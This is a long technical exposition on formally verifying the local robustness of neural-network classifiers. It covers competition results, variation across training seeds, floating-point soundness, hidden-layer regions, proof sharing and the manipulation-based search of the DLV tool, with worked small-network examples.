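Le and Cao (2026) report in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* that the verifier α,β-CROWN won the annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. It won again in 2026. Citing the 2025 competition report, they add that the vast majority of the cases it solved took no more than five minutes, and that more time brought few further results.

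In 2026, the main track had 3,373 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108. A deliberately simple tool solved 46% by searching for counterexamples and then trying to bound the margin without any splitting.

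The 94% covers many problems about aircraft, power grids or databases rather than image classification, and the proposers choose their own cases, so it does not measure success on typical images. For the CIFAR-100 problems, which use photographs in 100 classes and networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the proposers removed the images that a basic bounding method could already verify. On the 200 that remained, the winner found 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples and left 40 undecided.

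The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 input values, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their proposers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and set the radius at 1/255, which is one grey level.

Another set of problems came from networks whose designers had used certified training to make them easy to verify. Besides penalising errors on the training images, as ordinary training does, certified training penalises the worst result that quickly computed bounds allow anywhere in the ball around each image. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the most successful methods use interval bound propagation (the "IBP" in their title), which passes simple ranges through the network, as in the small example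 in the background section. The bounds are loose, but training adjusts the network until they become good enough.

The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for these networks. The results come from running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. All figures except the radii are percentages.

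| Images | L-infinity radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

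The undecided cases can affect a comparison between networks. At radius 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network has the higher certified accuracy. But if every undecided image were safe, the true figures would be 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wide one. The standard network's apparent advantage may therefore arise because it is easier to verify. The competition used 60 cases from these six networks, deliberately including 18 that had previously timed out. The winner solved 38 of the 60.

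Robustness also reduces ordinary accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for a radius of 8/255 misclassify more than two in five unchanged test images. A setting in the training method controls how much weight the worst-case penalty gets, and Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing methods at one setting each is misleading. They tuned several methods across the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and certified accuracy. Most of the methods performed better than originally reported, and recent progress looked much smaller than claimed, especially at larger radii.

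### Differences between training runs

Training a network involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seed, and stopped each when it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test images. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. They did the same with networks that classified photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost.

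The MNIST networks had almost identical accuracies, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The share of images with a proof of local robustness varied enormously:

| L-infinity radius | Average share proved (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |

The averages suggest part of the explanation. The certified share falls from more than four fifths at a radius of 0.006 to less than a quarter at 0.008, so the maximum safe radius of most images, or at least the maximum provable one, must lie in or near that range. A seed that shifts these radii by only 0.001 can change the share by tens of percentage points. The certified share at one radius therefore exaggerates what may be a small difference between networks, and the distribution of safe radii would be a steadier measure.

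On the Mars images, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius. Le and Cao compare these figures with the improvements in certified robustness claimed by eleven papers. The largest is 9.85 points, and none of the papers reports a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that many such improvements may be no larger than the variation between seeds. This is a good reason to ask for several seeds, but the comparison is indirect. Le and Cao used ordinary training, and networks trained for certified robustness, as they generally are in papers on the subject, could vary less. For the Mars images, the comparison also uses the radius with the largest variation, and even there the 11.8 points are not significantly above 9.85 in the statistical sense.

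They also tested whether a seed that produced a more robust network for some images did so for others, by splitting the 100 images into two halves and comparing each network's results on them. For MNIST the correlation between halves was at least 96.6%, so some of the networks really were more robust than others, and the best network on one half would have been a good choice for the other. For the Mars images the correlation fell as low as 31.1%. The variation between seeds affects general claims about a training method, and a network retrained with a new seed needs a new proof, but the variation doesn't weaken the proof for any particular network and image.

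### A fault detector for satellites

Small networks allow complete answers, and some have practical uses. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) examined software that detects faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn the satellite. The wheels' parts move constantly and nobody can repair them in orbit, so early warning is valuable.

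The software converts measurements of speed and friction into histograms, which record how often the friction jumps by various amounts. Two networks classify the histograms. Each has one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons, looks for one type of fault and returns either "no fault" or one of three levels of urgency. The networks are small enough that the verifier Marabou can always reach a definite answer. The region is a box of histograms, with a lower and an upper limit on each bar.

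Choosing the region was harder. Engineers care about disturbances to the measurements, and the experts whom Longuet and colleagues consulted suggested random noise, gradual drift, missing data and a change of scale. A norm ball around a histogram doesn't correspond directly to any of these. A tiny change in one measurement can move a friction jump from one bar of the histogram to the next, which changes both bars by a whole step. Longuet and colleagues couldn't verify the whole program, because nobody had designed its first stage to be verified. They verified the two networks and treated the result as added confidence in the program, not as a proof about it.

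Accuracy is also a separate matter here. The software correctly identified every instance of one fault type but rated 14.4% of the most urgent cases one level too low.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The proofs so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. A computer runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of almost every operation. A proof about the real-number function may therefore fail for the network as it runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity raise this problem in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025).

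An artificial network with one input x shows how this can happen:

- h = ReLU(x + 100,000,000)
- score A = h − 100,000,000
- score B = 1

In exact arithmetic, score A equals x for every relevant x. At x = 5 with a radius of 2, score A is therefore at least 3, the margin is at least 2 and the network is locally robust. But in the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. At x = 5 the sum rounds up to 100,000,008, so score A is 8 and the label is A. At x = 3 it rounds down to 100,000,000, so score A is 0 and the label is B. The running program therefore has a counterexample within the ball, even though the proof is correct in exact arithmetic.

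Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but somebody could insert them deliberately. Le and Cao cite a 2021 method by Jia and Rinard for constructing networks that exploit verifiers' numerical errors. Le and Cao also mention a set of test problems aimed at floating-point errors, from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, on which 3% of the verifiers' answers were wrong.

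The result can also depend on the machine. Rounding makes the order of additions matter, and different processors and software libraries add in different orders. Le and Cao report that in the 2025 competition, the same verification run could give different answers on different hardware for this reason. A proof about the deployed network would have to cover every order of operations that the system might use.

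The organisers of the 2026 competition faced the same problem when they checked counterexamples. They had previously accepted counterexamples that met the conditions within a small tolerance. This slightly enlarged the region, so one tool could prove a property while another found a "counterexample" to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly in the region and ran the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the resulting scores missed the condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but its counterexample couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the checks repeatable but doesn't settle what counts as a valid counterexample very close to a boundary.

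If every score the computer produces is within η of its exact value, a minimum margin above 2η in exact arithmetic guarantees the label on the computer too. For the small network at (2, 1), rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are less than a millionth. The minimum margin of 0.2 at radius 0.4 is far larger, so the proof also holds on any ordinary computer. At radius 0.4999999, the minimum margin is only 0.0000002, and rounding could change the label. For a large network, somebody has to establish η for the actual hardware and software. Even then, if a verifier reports only that the minimum margin is positive, it may not exceed 2η.

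## Regions in hidden layers

Local robustness restricts the region to the input space, but general safety also allows regions in hidden layers. Huang and colleagues justify this with the common view that deeper layers of a network compute "progressively more powerful invariants". An invariant is a quantity that stays the same when the input changes in a particular way. If a network has learned to ignore a digit's position in the image, slightly shifting the digit changes many pixels by a large amount but should barely change a deep layer's activation. A small box around that activation could then cover images that no small norm ball around the original image contains.

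When h2 is off, the small network's activation depends only on x1 + x2. The activation is therefore invariant to changes that preserve this sum, such as from (1, 2) to (0, 3), whether or not a person would tell the two inputs apart.

Another reason Huang and colleagues work in hidden layers is that a solver can handle one layer at a time much more easily than a whole network.

### How the regions fit together

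Let η_k be the region around the activation of x at layer k, and let φ_k be the function that layer k applies. Huang and colleagues also need a map ψ_k that takes activations of layer k back to layer k−1, and they usually take it to be the inverse of φ_k. Their Definition 6 sets three conditions:

1. η_k is a set of points in the space of layer k.
2. η_k contains the activation of x.
3. η_{k−1} ⊆ ψ_k(η_k).

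The third and most important condition requires the region at layer k, mapped back, to cover the region at layer k−1. If ψ_k(η_k) is the set of all activations that φ_k maps into η_k, then φ_k must map every point of the earlier region into the later one.

Safety at layer k then implies safety at layer k−1:

1. Take any activation a in η_{k−1}.
2. By the third condition, φ_k(a) lies in η_k.
3. The network is safe for η_k, so the remaining layers give φ_k(a) the label of x.
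4. The network computes φ_k(a) on the way to the label of a, so a has the label of x too.

Repeating the argument leads back to layer 0, so a proof at any hidden layer also covers the input region. (Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for manipulations, under a further condition on their steps.)

The converse fails because η_k can contain activations that no point of η_{k−1} produces. If one of these activations gets a different label, the network is unsafe at layer k but may still be safe at layer k−1. The two claims are equivalent if η_k contains exactly the activations that η_{k−1} produces.

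### A box and a diamond

In the small network, the L-infinity ball of radius 0.4 around (2, 1) is safe, with a minimum margin of 0.2. Inside it, x1 runs from 1.6 to 2.4 and x2 from 0.6 to 1.4. The activation of (2, 1) is (3, 1), and the two hidden neurons have these ranges:

- h1 = x1 + x2 runs from 2.2 to 3.8.
- h2 = x1 − x2 runs from 0.2 to 1.8.

The box [2.2, 3.8] × [0.2, 1.8] therefore contains every activation that the ball produces, and it satisfies all three conditions. But the network is unsafe for the box, because at the corner (2.2, 1.8) score A is 2.2 and score B is 2.8, so the margin of A is −0.6.

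No input in the ball produces that corner. Solving x1 + x2 = 2.2 and x1 − x2 = 1.8 gives a single input, (2, 0.2), which is 0.8 away from (2, 1). Its label is B, but it lies outside the ball, and the ball is still safe.

The activations that the ball produces form a diamond with corners at (2.2, 1), (3, 0.2), (3.8, 1) and (3, 1.8), which fills half of the box. The margin of A is h1 − h2 − 1. Within the diamond, it is lowest along the edge from (2.2, 1) to (3, 1.8), where it equals 0.2, the same minimum as in the ball.

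For an input ball of radius r, the minimum margin is 1 − 4r over the box and 1 − 2r over the diamond, so the box can prove safety only for radii below 0.25, half the true limit of 0.5. Verifiers still use boxes because they take little memory to store and little computation to compare. The diamond is simple only because both neurons stay on throughout the ball. When neurons switch on and off within the ball, the exact set of activations bends at each switch, and after several layers it can have a very large number of pieces.

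### Preimages and unreachable activations

Because of such cases, Huang and colleagues count a hidden-layer counterexample against the input region only if its preimage at layer 0 shares a point with η_0. The corner (2.2, 1.8) fails this check, so it is a false alarm.

One false alarm doesn't prove the ball safe, since another counterexample in the box could be real. In this example, the check has to rule out every activation with h1 − h2 ≤ 1. Since h1 − h2 = 2·x2, these activations come only from inputs with x2 ≤ 0.5, and the ball contains no such inputs.

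An analysis can also start in a hidden layer without an input region. In that case, Huang and colleagues suggest checking only whether some input produces the activation and gets a different label from x. The corner passes this weaker check because (2, 0.2) produces it and has the label B. The corner is therefore a counterexample when there is no input region, although it is a false alarm when the input region is the ball.

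Some activations have no preimage. A box of half-width 1.2 around (3, 1) contains (3, −0.1), but no input produces that activation because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Activations with only positive values can also be unreachable. If x1 and x2 were pixel values, they could not be negative, so x1 − x2 could never exceed x1 + x2, and no input would produce (1, 2).

In a real network, nearly all the points in a box can be unreachable, meaning that no input produces them. At the first layer of Huang and colleagues' MNIST network, the activation space has 21,632 dimensions, but the activations of all possible images form a set with at most 784. That set has zero volume inside any box that has some width in every direction.

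Huang and colleagues say that activations with no corresponding input can safely be discarded. This fits the wording of general safety, which covers activations α(y, k), each belonging to some input y. On this reading, a hidden-layer region is safe exactly when the set of all inputs whose activations lie in it is safe. A verifier that proves the label for the whole region, including activations that no input produces, proves more than the definition requires.

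Discarding is safe only if the search for an input is thorough, and many layers can't be inverted exactly. The preimage of (3, 0), for example, is a half-line. Any point on it gives the label, since they all share one, but a single point isn't always enough to tell whether the half-line meets the input region. If the region is a ball of radius 0.4 around (1, 2), a solver that returned (0, 3) would suggest a false alarm, although the half-line also contains (1, 2). Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring the solver, at each layer on the way back, to find a point inside that layer's region.

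Max-pooling layers, which are common in image networks, keep only the largest value in each small block of neurons. To map a changed output back, Huang and colleagues replace the largest value in the block and keep the other values from x. Suppose a block contains 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Changing 0.9 to 0.5 gives an output of 0.5. The same method can't give an output of 0.2, because the block would still contain 0.3, although a block of four 0.2s would produce it. A solver that relies on this shortcut can therefore miss an input that exists, and discarding the activation might discard a real counterexample.

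### Whether people can judge hidden activations

Assumption 1 relies on a human observer to judge, at every layer, which activations are close enough to that of x. In *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”*, computer scientist Lindsey Kuper (2016) wrote that she did not understand what this means beyond the input layer. A person can compare two pictures, but would find it very hard to decide whether a vector of activations is "close" to what it should be. In the MNIST network, they would have to compare two lists of 21,632 numbers.

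One possible reply is that people should judge the images that produce the activations. In the small network, both neurons are on throughout the box, and the inputs that land in it are exactly those within L1 distance 0.8 of (2, 1). Asking whether the activations in the box are close enough to (3, 1) therefore amounts to asking whether all the inputs in that L1 ball belong to one class. The question now makes sense, but it concerns a region twice the size of the original ball.

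For larger networks, the set of images whose activations lie in a region is much harder to describe, and it can extend far from x. Even the smallest box around (3, 0) contains the activations of (1, 2), (0, 3) and every other input on the same half-line. If people would give two of these inputs different classes, the network must mislabel one of them, and a proof of safety would not reveal the error.

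People can inspect samples from a region by mapping activations back to images. Kuper pointed to a street sign in the paper as a supposedly adversarial image with a change that a person could easily see. Huang and colleagues also describe the changes to some of their small photographs as recognisable. A person can see a change and still give the image the same class, but inspecting a few samples can't establish that everyone would give the same class throughout the region.

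### Hidden regions as steps in a proof

Kuper's question no longer matters if people only have to judge the input region, because the hidden regions then need no human meaning. They only have to satisfy the covering condition, so a verifier can use whatever shape makes the proof easiest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that such enlarged regions must include every activation an input can produce, and may also include activations that no input can produce.

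Later work fits this interpretation. In the 2018 survey, Huang and colleagues adapt the earlier paper's definition of safety but state it only for regions of inputs. They discuss hidden layers when describing the verification method, where robustness at a deeper layer implies robustness at a shallower one.

The assumption that people would put all the images in a region in one class fits the original experiments less well, because most of the image classifier experiments start in a hidden layer. In these experiments, the software selects the neurons whose values are furthest from the layer's average and lets each vary within an interval. Huang and colleagues think changes to these neurons are especially likely to change the label. Selecting neurons this way is sensible when looking for counterexamples, but it gives no reason to think that people would put all the corresponding images in one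 class.

Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, use hidden regions only as steps in a proof. They first prove that every activation in some region T at layer k, which they call a template, leads to the required label. For a new input region, the verifier computes a set S that contains all the activations that region produces at layer k. If S lies inside T, the proof is complete and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

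In the small network, one template can cover different kinds of change. The L-infinity ball of radius 0.2 around (2, 1) produces the box [2.6, 3.4] × [0.6, 1.4], where the margin of A is at least 0.2. If x1 may instead change by up to 0.4 while x2 stays fixed, the region extends outside the ball, but h1 and h2 have the same ranges as before, so the template immediately proves this region safe too.

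Fischer and colleagues measured how often this happens on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons. They chose 1,000 images that the verifier had proved safe for an L-infinity ball, and placed a 2 × 2 patch at two positions on each. Pixels in a patch can take any value, so the patch region is not contained in the ball. The table shows how often the verifier's box for the patch still lay inside its box for the ball.

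| L-infinity radius | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 3 (%) | Layer 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.40 | 77.65 | 82.70 |
| 0.2 | 62.85 | 82.40 | 86.60 |

One would expect this increase with depth if deeper layers ignore more of the irrelevant detail, and Fischer and colleagues observed that the activations of similar images move closer together as they pass through the network. But they also point out that the verifier's boxes become looser at every layer, and a looser box for the ball is more likely to contain the box for the patch. They conjecture that both effects contribute, so the table is only weak evidence about invariants.

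The result also depends heavily on the network. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) compares seven-layer networks trained in six ways. Later layers consistently had higher containment rates. Networks trained for certified robustness generally had higher rates than the others, but even among them the rate at layer 2 on MNIST ranged from less than 60% to about 80%. In a larger test on CIFAR-10 photographs, templates at layers 2 and 3 of an ordinarily trained network contained 0.0% of the cases.

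Das and colleagues trace many of the failures to neurons that a verifier cannot classify as always on or always off. A neuron that is uncertain in this way for one case is also uncertain for any template that contains the case. A template that covers many different cases therefore accumulates uncertain neurons, which loosen the bounds until the verifier can no longer prove the template safe.

Choosing where to put the template also involves a trade-off. If every layer takes equally long, a match at layer 2 of 7 saves five sevenths of the work, while a match at layer 6 saves one seventh. Always using layers 2 and 3 made verification up to 1.91 times as fast in one set of tests, but up to 14% slower where few cases matched. A method that chose the layers automatically, and used no templates when a small sample suggested they would not help, was on average 1.13 times as fast as always using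 layers 2 and 3.

Hidden regions can also help in training. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) adopts a method by Balunović and Vechev that freezes the earlier layers and searches a convex region of hidden activations for adversarial points. This training may correct errors at points that no image could produce.

*The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023) instead changes the network so that a guarantee in a hidden layer is easy to convert into one about the input. It first applies principal component analysis, which describes each input by its coordinates along a few directions in which the data vary most. If the rest of the classifier is robust for radius δ in this smaller space, the whole classifier is robust for radius δ/√n on inputs with n values. For MNIST, √784 is 28, so robustness for radius 2.8 in the smaller space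 guarantees robustness for radius 0.1 in pixel space. Because the final guarantee covers an ordinary input region, nobody has to judge distances in the smaller space.

### Hidden regions as claims about features

A hidden-layer region could also be meaningful in itself, as the set of cases in which the image's features stay roughly the same. Huang and colleagues similarly say that a region may consist of all points "whose salient features are of the same type". Kuper's question then becomes whether people recognise the network's features.

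Two images that look the same to a person may have distant activations in a hidden layer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) treats each neuron in the last hidden layer as a feature, meaning a function from the input to a number. A feature is robust if it still correlates with the class when someone changes the input in the worst permitted way. Some features are useful for classification but not robust, and these can change greatly while a person sees hardly any difference. Features in this sense are properties of the classifier, so a claim that they stay similar is not a claim about what people see.

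Some researchers therefore define features in the image itself. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), a feature is a set of input dimensions. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) defines a region as all the images obtained by changing x along a chosen feature by up to a stated amount. In both cases, the points in the region are images that people can look at.

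Another approach uses a generative model, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The verifier defines its region in the space of latent codes, which comes before the classifier. Every code produces an image, so the region has no unreachable points. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) names two earlier methods of this kind, ApproxLine and GCERT, and says they are appealing because changes in weather or facial features are too complicated to describe by a formula or a pixel distance. This approach is a more convenient form of the preimage reply to Kuper, because the generator supplies the images directly.

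The guarantee is then relevant only to the extent that the generator is realistic. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that a specification built this way may not match the real changes it is meant to represent. It proposes that people check both the changes the generator has learned and the counterexamples the verifier finds.

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also verifies controllers over regions of a learned latent space, in this case convex polytopes. To test robustness, it adds brightened and motion-blurred images and keeps the required driving action unchanged. The designers judge that a blurred road requires the same action. They can justify this by looking at the images, and do not infer it from distances in the latent space.

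*Semantic Robustness Certification* makes a claim about features in the embedding space of a vision-language model, a hidden space that represents both pictures and text. It uses text prompts to identify directions of change, then calculates how far an embedding can move in each direction before the prediction changes. This avoids training a generator for each kind of change. But an embedding moved towards a description of rain may not be the embedding of any photograph of rain, so the link to human judgement depends on how well the prompt represents the change.

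The most readable regions are those with named features. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, used a generator with an internal layer of concepts, such as visible attributes of a bird, each either present or absent. They certified robustness both in its latent space and in its concept space, using randomised smoothing. This method adds random noise many times and returns the most frequent label. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the label is constant within an L2 distance of

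R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most frequent labels and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.1 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, R is about 0.13. For concepts, the noise flips each one with a fixed probability, and the certificate gives a number of flips that cannot change the label. Both certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, and in practice they hold only with a stated confidence, because the probabilities come from sampling.

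Zhang and colleagues also compared an ordinary classifier with one that must base its decisions on concepts. On generated pictures of birds, the concept-based classifier changed its label more often than the ordinary one at every perturbation strength they tried. After correction for multiple tests, the difference was statistically significant only when they flipped five concepts. On a dataset with ten broader classes, both classifiers were almost perfectly robust. They conclude that making a hidden layer interpretable does not by itself make a network robust.

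Named concepts let a person understand the region, but they may then reject Assumption 1. The bird dataset has 200 species, and the generator's concept layer represents 15 of their attributes. Flipping five of these attributes could turn a picture of one species into a picture of another, and the classifier would then be right to change its label.

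## Manipulations and finite search of a region

A region in the input layer or a hidden layer usually contains infinitely many activations, so no program can run the network on all of them. Most of the verifiers described so far compute bounds that hold for many points at once. Huang and colleagues' method instead moves through the region in steps and runs the network only at the points it reaches. Their definitions specify how thorough this search must be to count as a proof.

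### Steps that surround a point

A manipulation turns one activation of a layer into another. Huang and colleagues want manipulations to model scratches, bad weather or a changed camera angle, and they leave the choice of manipulations to the user. Their experiments use simpler manipulations, each of which adds a fixed amount to some of the selected numbers in the activation, subtracts it from others, and leaves the rest unchanged.

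Every manipulation has a box whose opposite corners are the old and new activations. In the small network, a manipulation that changes the input from (2, 1) to (2.2, 0.8) has the box [2, 2.2] × [0.8, 1].

Under Definition 2, a set of manipulations is valid at an activation if the activation lies strictly inside the union of their boxes. In two dimensions, four diagonal steps form a valid set because their boxes make up a rectangle around the activation. Four steps along the axes do not form a valid set, since their boxes are line segments and their union is a cross with no interior. Each box extends in only one direction along each axis, so a valid set in n dimensions needs at least 2^n manipulations, which is about 1.4 × 10^45 for 150 dimensions.

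### Ladders

A ladder is a finite sequence of activations in the region. It starts at the activation of x, and each later activation comes from applying a valid manipulation to the previous one. The ladder ends where the next step would leave the region.

In the L-infinity ball of radius 0.4 around (2, 1), with steps that change each input by 0.2 or leave it unchanged, one ladder is (2, 1), (2.2, 0.8), (2.4, 0.6). All three points have the label A. The next step in the same direction would lead to (2.6, 0.4), which is outside the ball. If the radius is 0.6, the ladder also includes (2.6, 0.4), which has the label B, so the label changes once along the ladder.

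Definition 4 counts these changes. The total variation of a region is the largest number of label changes along any ladder in a given set, and the region is a 0-variation if no ladder has any. A single ladder misses most of the region, so Huang and colleagues impose two conditions on the set:

- It is complete if, at every activation on a ladder, each valid manipulation also leads to the next activation of some ladder in the set. The ladders then form a tree with a branch for every possible step.
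- It is covering if the boxes of the steps along the ladders together contain the whole region.

("Complete" describes the set of ladders here and has nothing to do with a complete verifier.)

Under Definition 5, a network is safe for x with respect to a region η and a set of manipulations Δ, written N, η, Δ ⊨ x, if η is a 0-variation for a complete and covering set of ladders.

Huang and colleagues describe earlier attacks in the same terms. An attack that repeatedly follows the slope of the network's error tests a single ladder without branches. This can find a counterexample efficiently, but the ladder doesn't cover the region.

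### When the finite search is a proof

General safety implies safety with respect to manipulations (Theorem 1), because if every activation in the region has the same label as x, so does every activation on a ladder. A label change on a ladder therefore shows that the region violates general safety, although a change in a hidden layer may not mean that the input region is unsafe.

The converse matters more for verification. By Theorem 2, safety with respect to manipulations implies general safety if the manipulations are minimal. A manipulation is minimal (Definition 3) if no intermediate activation both splits it into two smaller manipulations and has a label different from the labels at both ends. The labels at the ends may differ from each other, because the search detects that change.

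A step from (2, 0.4) to (0, 0.9) in the small network is not minimal. Both ends have the label B, but halfway between them, at (1, 0.65), score A is 1.65 and score B is 1.35. The label there is A, and checking only the ends would miss it.

The proof of Theorem 2 is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the search finds no label change, but some activation b in the region has a different label from x.
2. The ladders cover the region, so b lies in the box of some step.
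3. Both ends of that step are on ladders and have the label of x.
4. The label of b therefore differs from those at both ends, so the step is not minimal.

### Checking minimality

Showing that a step is minimal requires ruling out hidden label changes inside its box. When both ends of the step have the same label, this means proving that the network is safe throughout the box, which is the original problem on a smaller region. In a continuous space, Theorem 2 therefore gives a condition for trusting the search, but no way to check that condition.

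Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical, and that deciding whether a given set is minimal is generally intractable for a deep network. Their solution relies on images being discrete. If a pixel has 256 possible values, no value lies between adjacent grey levels, so a search that changes every combination of pixels in steps of one grey level cannot miss an image. *Safety verification for deep neural networks* (Kwiatkowska, 2018) likewise gives unit steps as its example of minimal manipulations.

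This makes the theorem usable in principle, but the search then requires running the network on every image in the region. Even if each pixel of an MNIST image can change by only one grey level, the region has up to 3^784 images (see the background section). Huang and colleagues call the unit-step search exhaustive but impractical.

Discrete images produce only finitely many activations in a hidden layer, but these activations don't lie on a regular grid, and their spacing depends on the weights. A step of 1 in a hidden neuron's value is therefore the user's choice, unlike a step of one grey level, which is the smallest possible change to a pixel.

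### Refinement by layer

Since nobody can confirm that the steps are minimal, Huang and colleagues try to make them finer as the analysis moves deeper into the network. Definition 7 calls a manipulation at layer k−1 refinable at layer k if a chain of valid manipulations at layer k starts at the activation that the old point produces and ends exactly at the one that the new point produces.

In the small network, suppose a step takes the input from (2, 1) to (2.2, 1.2), which moves the hidden activation from (3, 1) to (3.4, 1). If the hidden layer has a manipulation that raises h1 by 0.1, applying it four times produces the same change. It also passes through the activations (3.1, 1), (3.2, 1) and (3.3, 1), which belong to the inputs (2.05, 1.05), (2.1, 1.1) and (2.15, 1.15) that the input search skipped.

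If every valid manipulation at every point of the earlier region is refinable in this way, the manipulations at layer k are a refinement by layer. By Theorem 3, safety with respect to the manipulations at layer k then implies safety with respect to those at layer k−1. This is because every step at layer k−1 corresponds to a chain at layer k, and if the label never changes along the chain, it is the same at both ends.

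A deeper search therefore detects every label change that the shallower search detects, and possibly more. But Theorem 3 doesn't show that the deeper steps are minimal, so the deeper search can still miss label changes between them.

The software also relaxes the condition, because exact refinement tended to produce very small steps and require an unacceptable amount of computation. Definition 9 lets the chain end near its target, as long as the target lies in the box of the last step and that step is no longer than a chosen precision ε. This weakens the guarantee, because the search may never test the target itself. Both ends of the last step could have the same label as x while the target has a different one. Theorem 3 as stated does not cover that case.

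### Nine points that miss a boundary

Huang and colleagues illustrate refinement with a network that classifies points in a plane as above or below a curve. The network has two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons and two outputs. They trained it on 5,000 points, and its accuracy is above 99%.

The input is x = (3.59, 1.11), and the region extends 1 from x in each direction, giving the square [2.59, 4.59] × [0.11, 2.11]. Each manipulation changes one or both coordinates by 1. The eight possible manipulations of x lead to the corners of the square and the midpoints of its sides, so the search tests nine points including x.

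All nine points have the same label, and the boxes of the eight steps cover the square. The network is therefore safe with respect to these manipulations. But the label changes between the test points, so the network isn't safe in the general sense. The steps are not minimal, and Theorem 2 doesn't apply.

The software then moves to the first hidden layer. It selects two of the 20 neurons and lets their values vary, neuron 17 by up to 3.6 and neuron 19 by up to 3.52. It chooses steps that refine the input steps to within the relaxed precision, and maps the resulting activations back to the plane. The values of two active ReLU neurons usually determine the input, because each is a linear function of the two inputs. One of these additional points has a different label, so the software reports the network unsafe.

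The example shows why refinement is useful and why a "safe" result can be wrong. The first search covered the region in the sense of Definition 5 but still gave the wrong answer about general safety. The second search found the label change because one of its points happened to fall in the part of the region belonging to the other class. If that part had been narrower, the second search could have missed it too.

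### Dividing the search into features

With three values per dimension, two dimensions give nine points and 150 dimensions give 3 to the power 150, a 72-digit number. To avoid this growth, Huang and colleagues divide the selected dimensions into small groups, which they call features, and assume the features are independent, so that the software can manipulate them one at a time.

In the MNIST experiments, each feature has five dimensions, so 150 dimensions form 30 features. Each feature has 3^5 = 243 combinations of values. A single-path search goes through the features once in a fixed order and tests about 30 × 243 = 7,290 points. A multi-path search tries different orders, which takes longer but may find counterexamples closer to the original image.

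Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the small network starts at (0.6, 0.9), where the label is A, and x1 and x2 are features that can each change by 0.3 in either direction. Changing either feature alone leaves the label at A. Lowering both gives (0.3, 0.6), where score A is 0.9 and score B is 1, so the label is B. A search that always returns to the original input before trying the next feature finds no counterexample. A single path finds it by moving to (0.3, 0.9) and then varying x2, but not if it moves to (0.9, 0.9) first.

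### The DLV experiments

Huang and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called DLV (Deep Learning Verification) and ran it on a laptop. DLV uses Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas, to compute regions and steps and to map activations back to images. Unlike the example in the plane, the image experiments started in a hidden layer, and each selected neuron's activation could rise or fall by 1.

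| Images | Starting layer | Neurons selected | Outcome | Time to find a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1 | up to 150 of 21,632 | Label changes for most images within 100 changed neurons | Up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1 | up to 500 | Counterexamples with visible changes | Seconds to 20 minutes |
| German traffic signs | 1 | up to 1,000 | Stop sign became a speed limit of 30 | Seconds to about 20 minutes |
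| ImageNet photographs (VGG16) | 2 | up to 20,000 of 3,211,264 | One street sign unsafe, another reported safe | Not stated |

The MNIST network had 600,810 parameters and an accuracy above 99%. Altering fewer than 30 neurons changed the label of some images. When the researchers limited the search to 40 neurons in the first layer, DLV could analyse some images through to the output layer and report them safe at every hidden layer.

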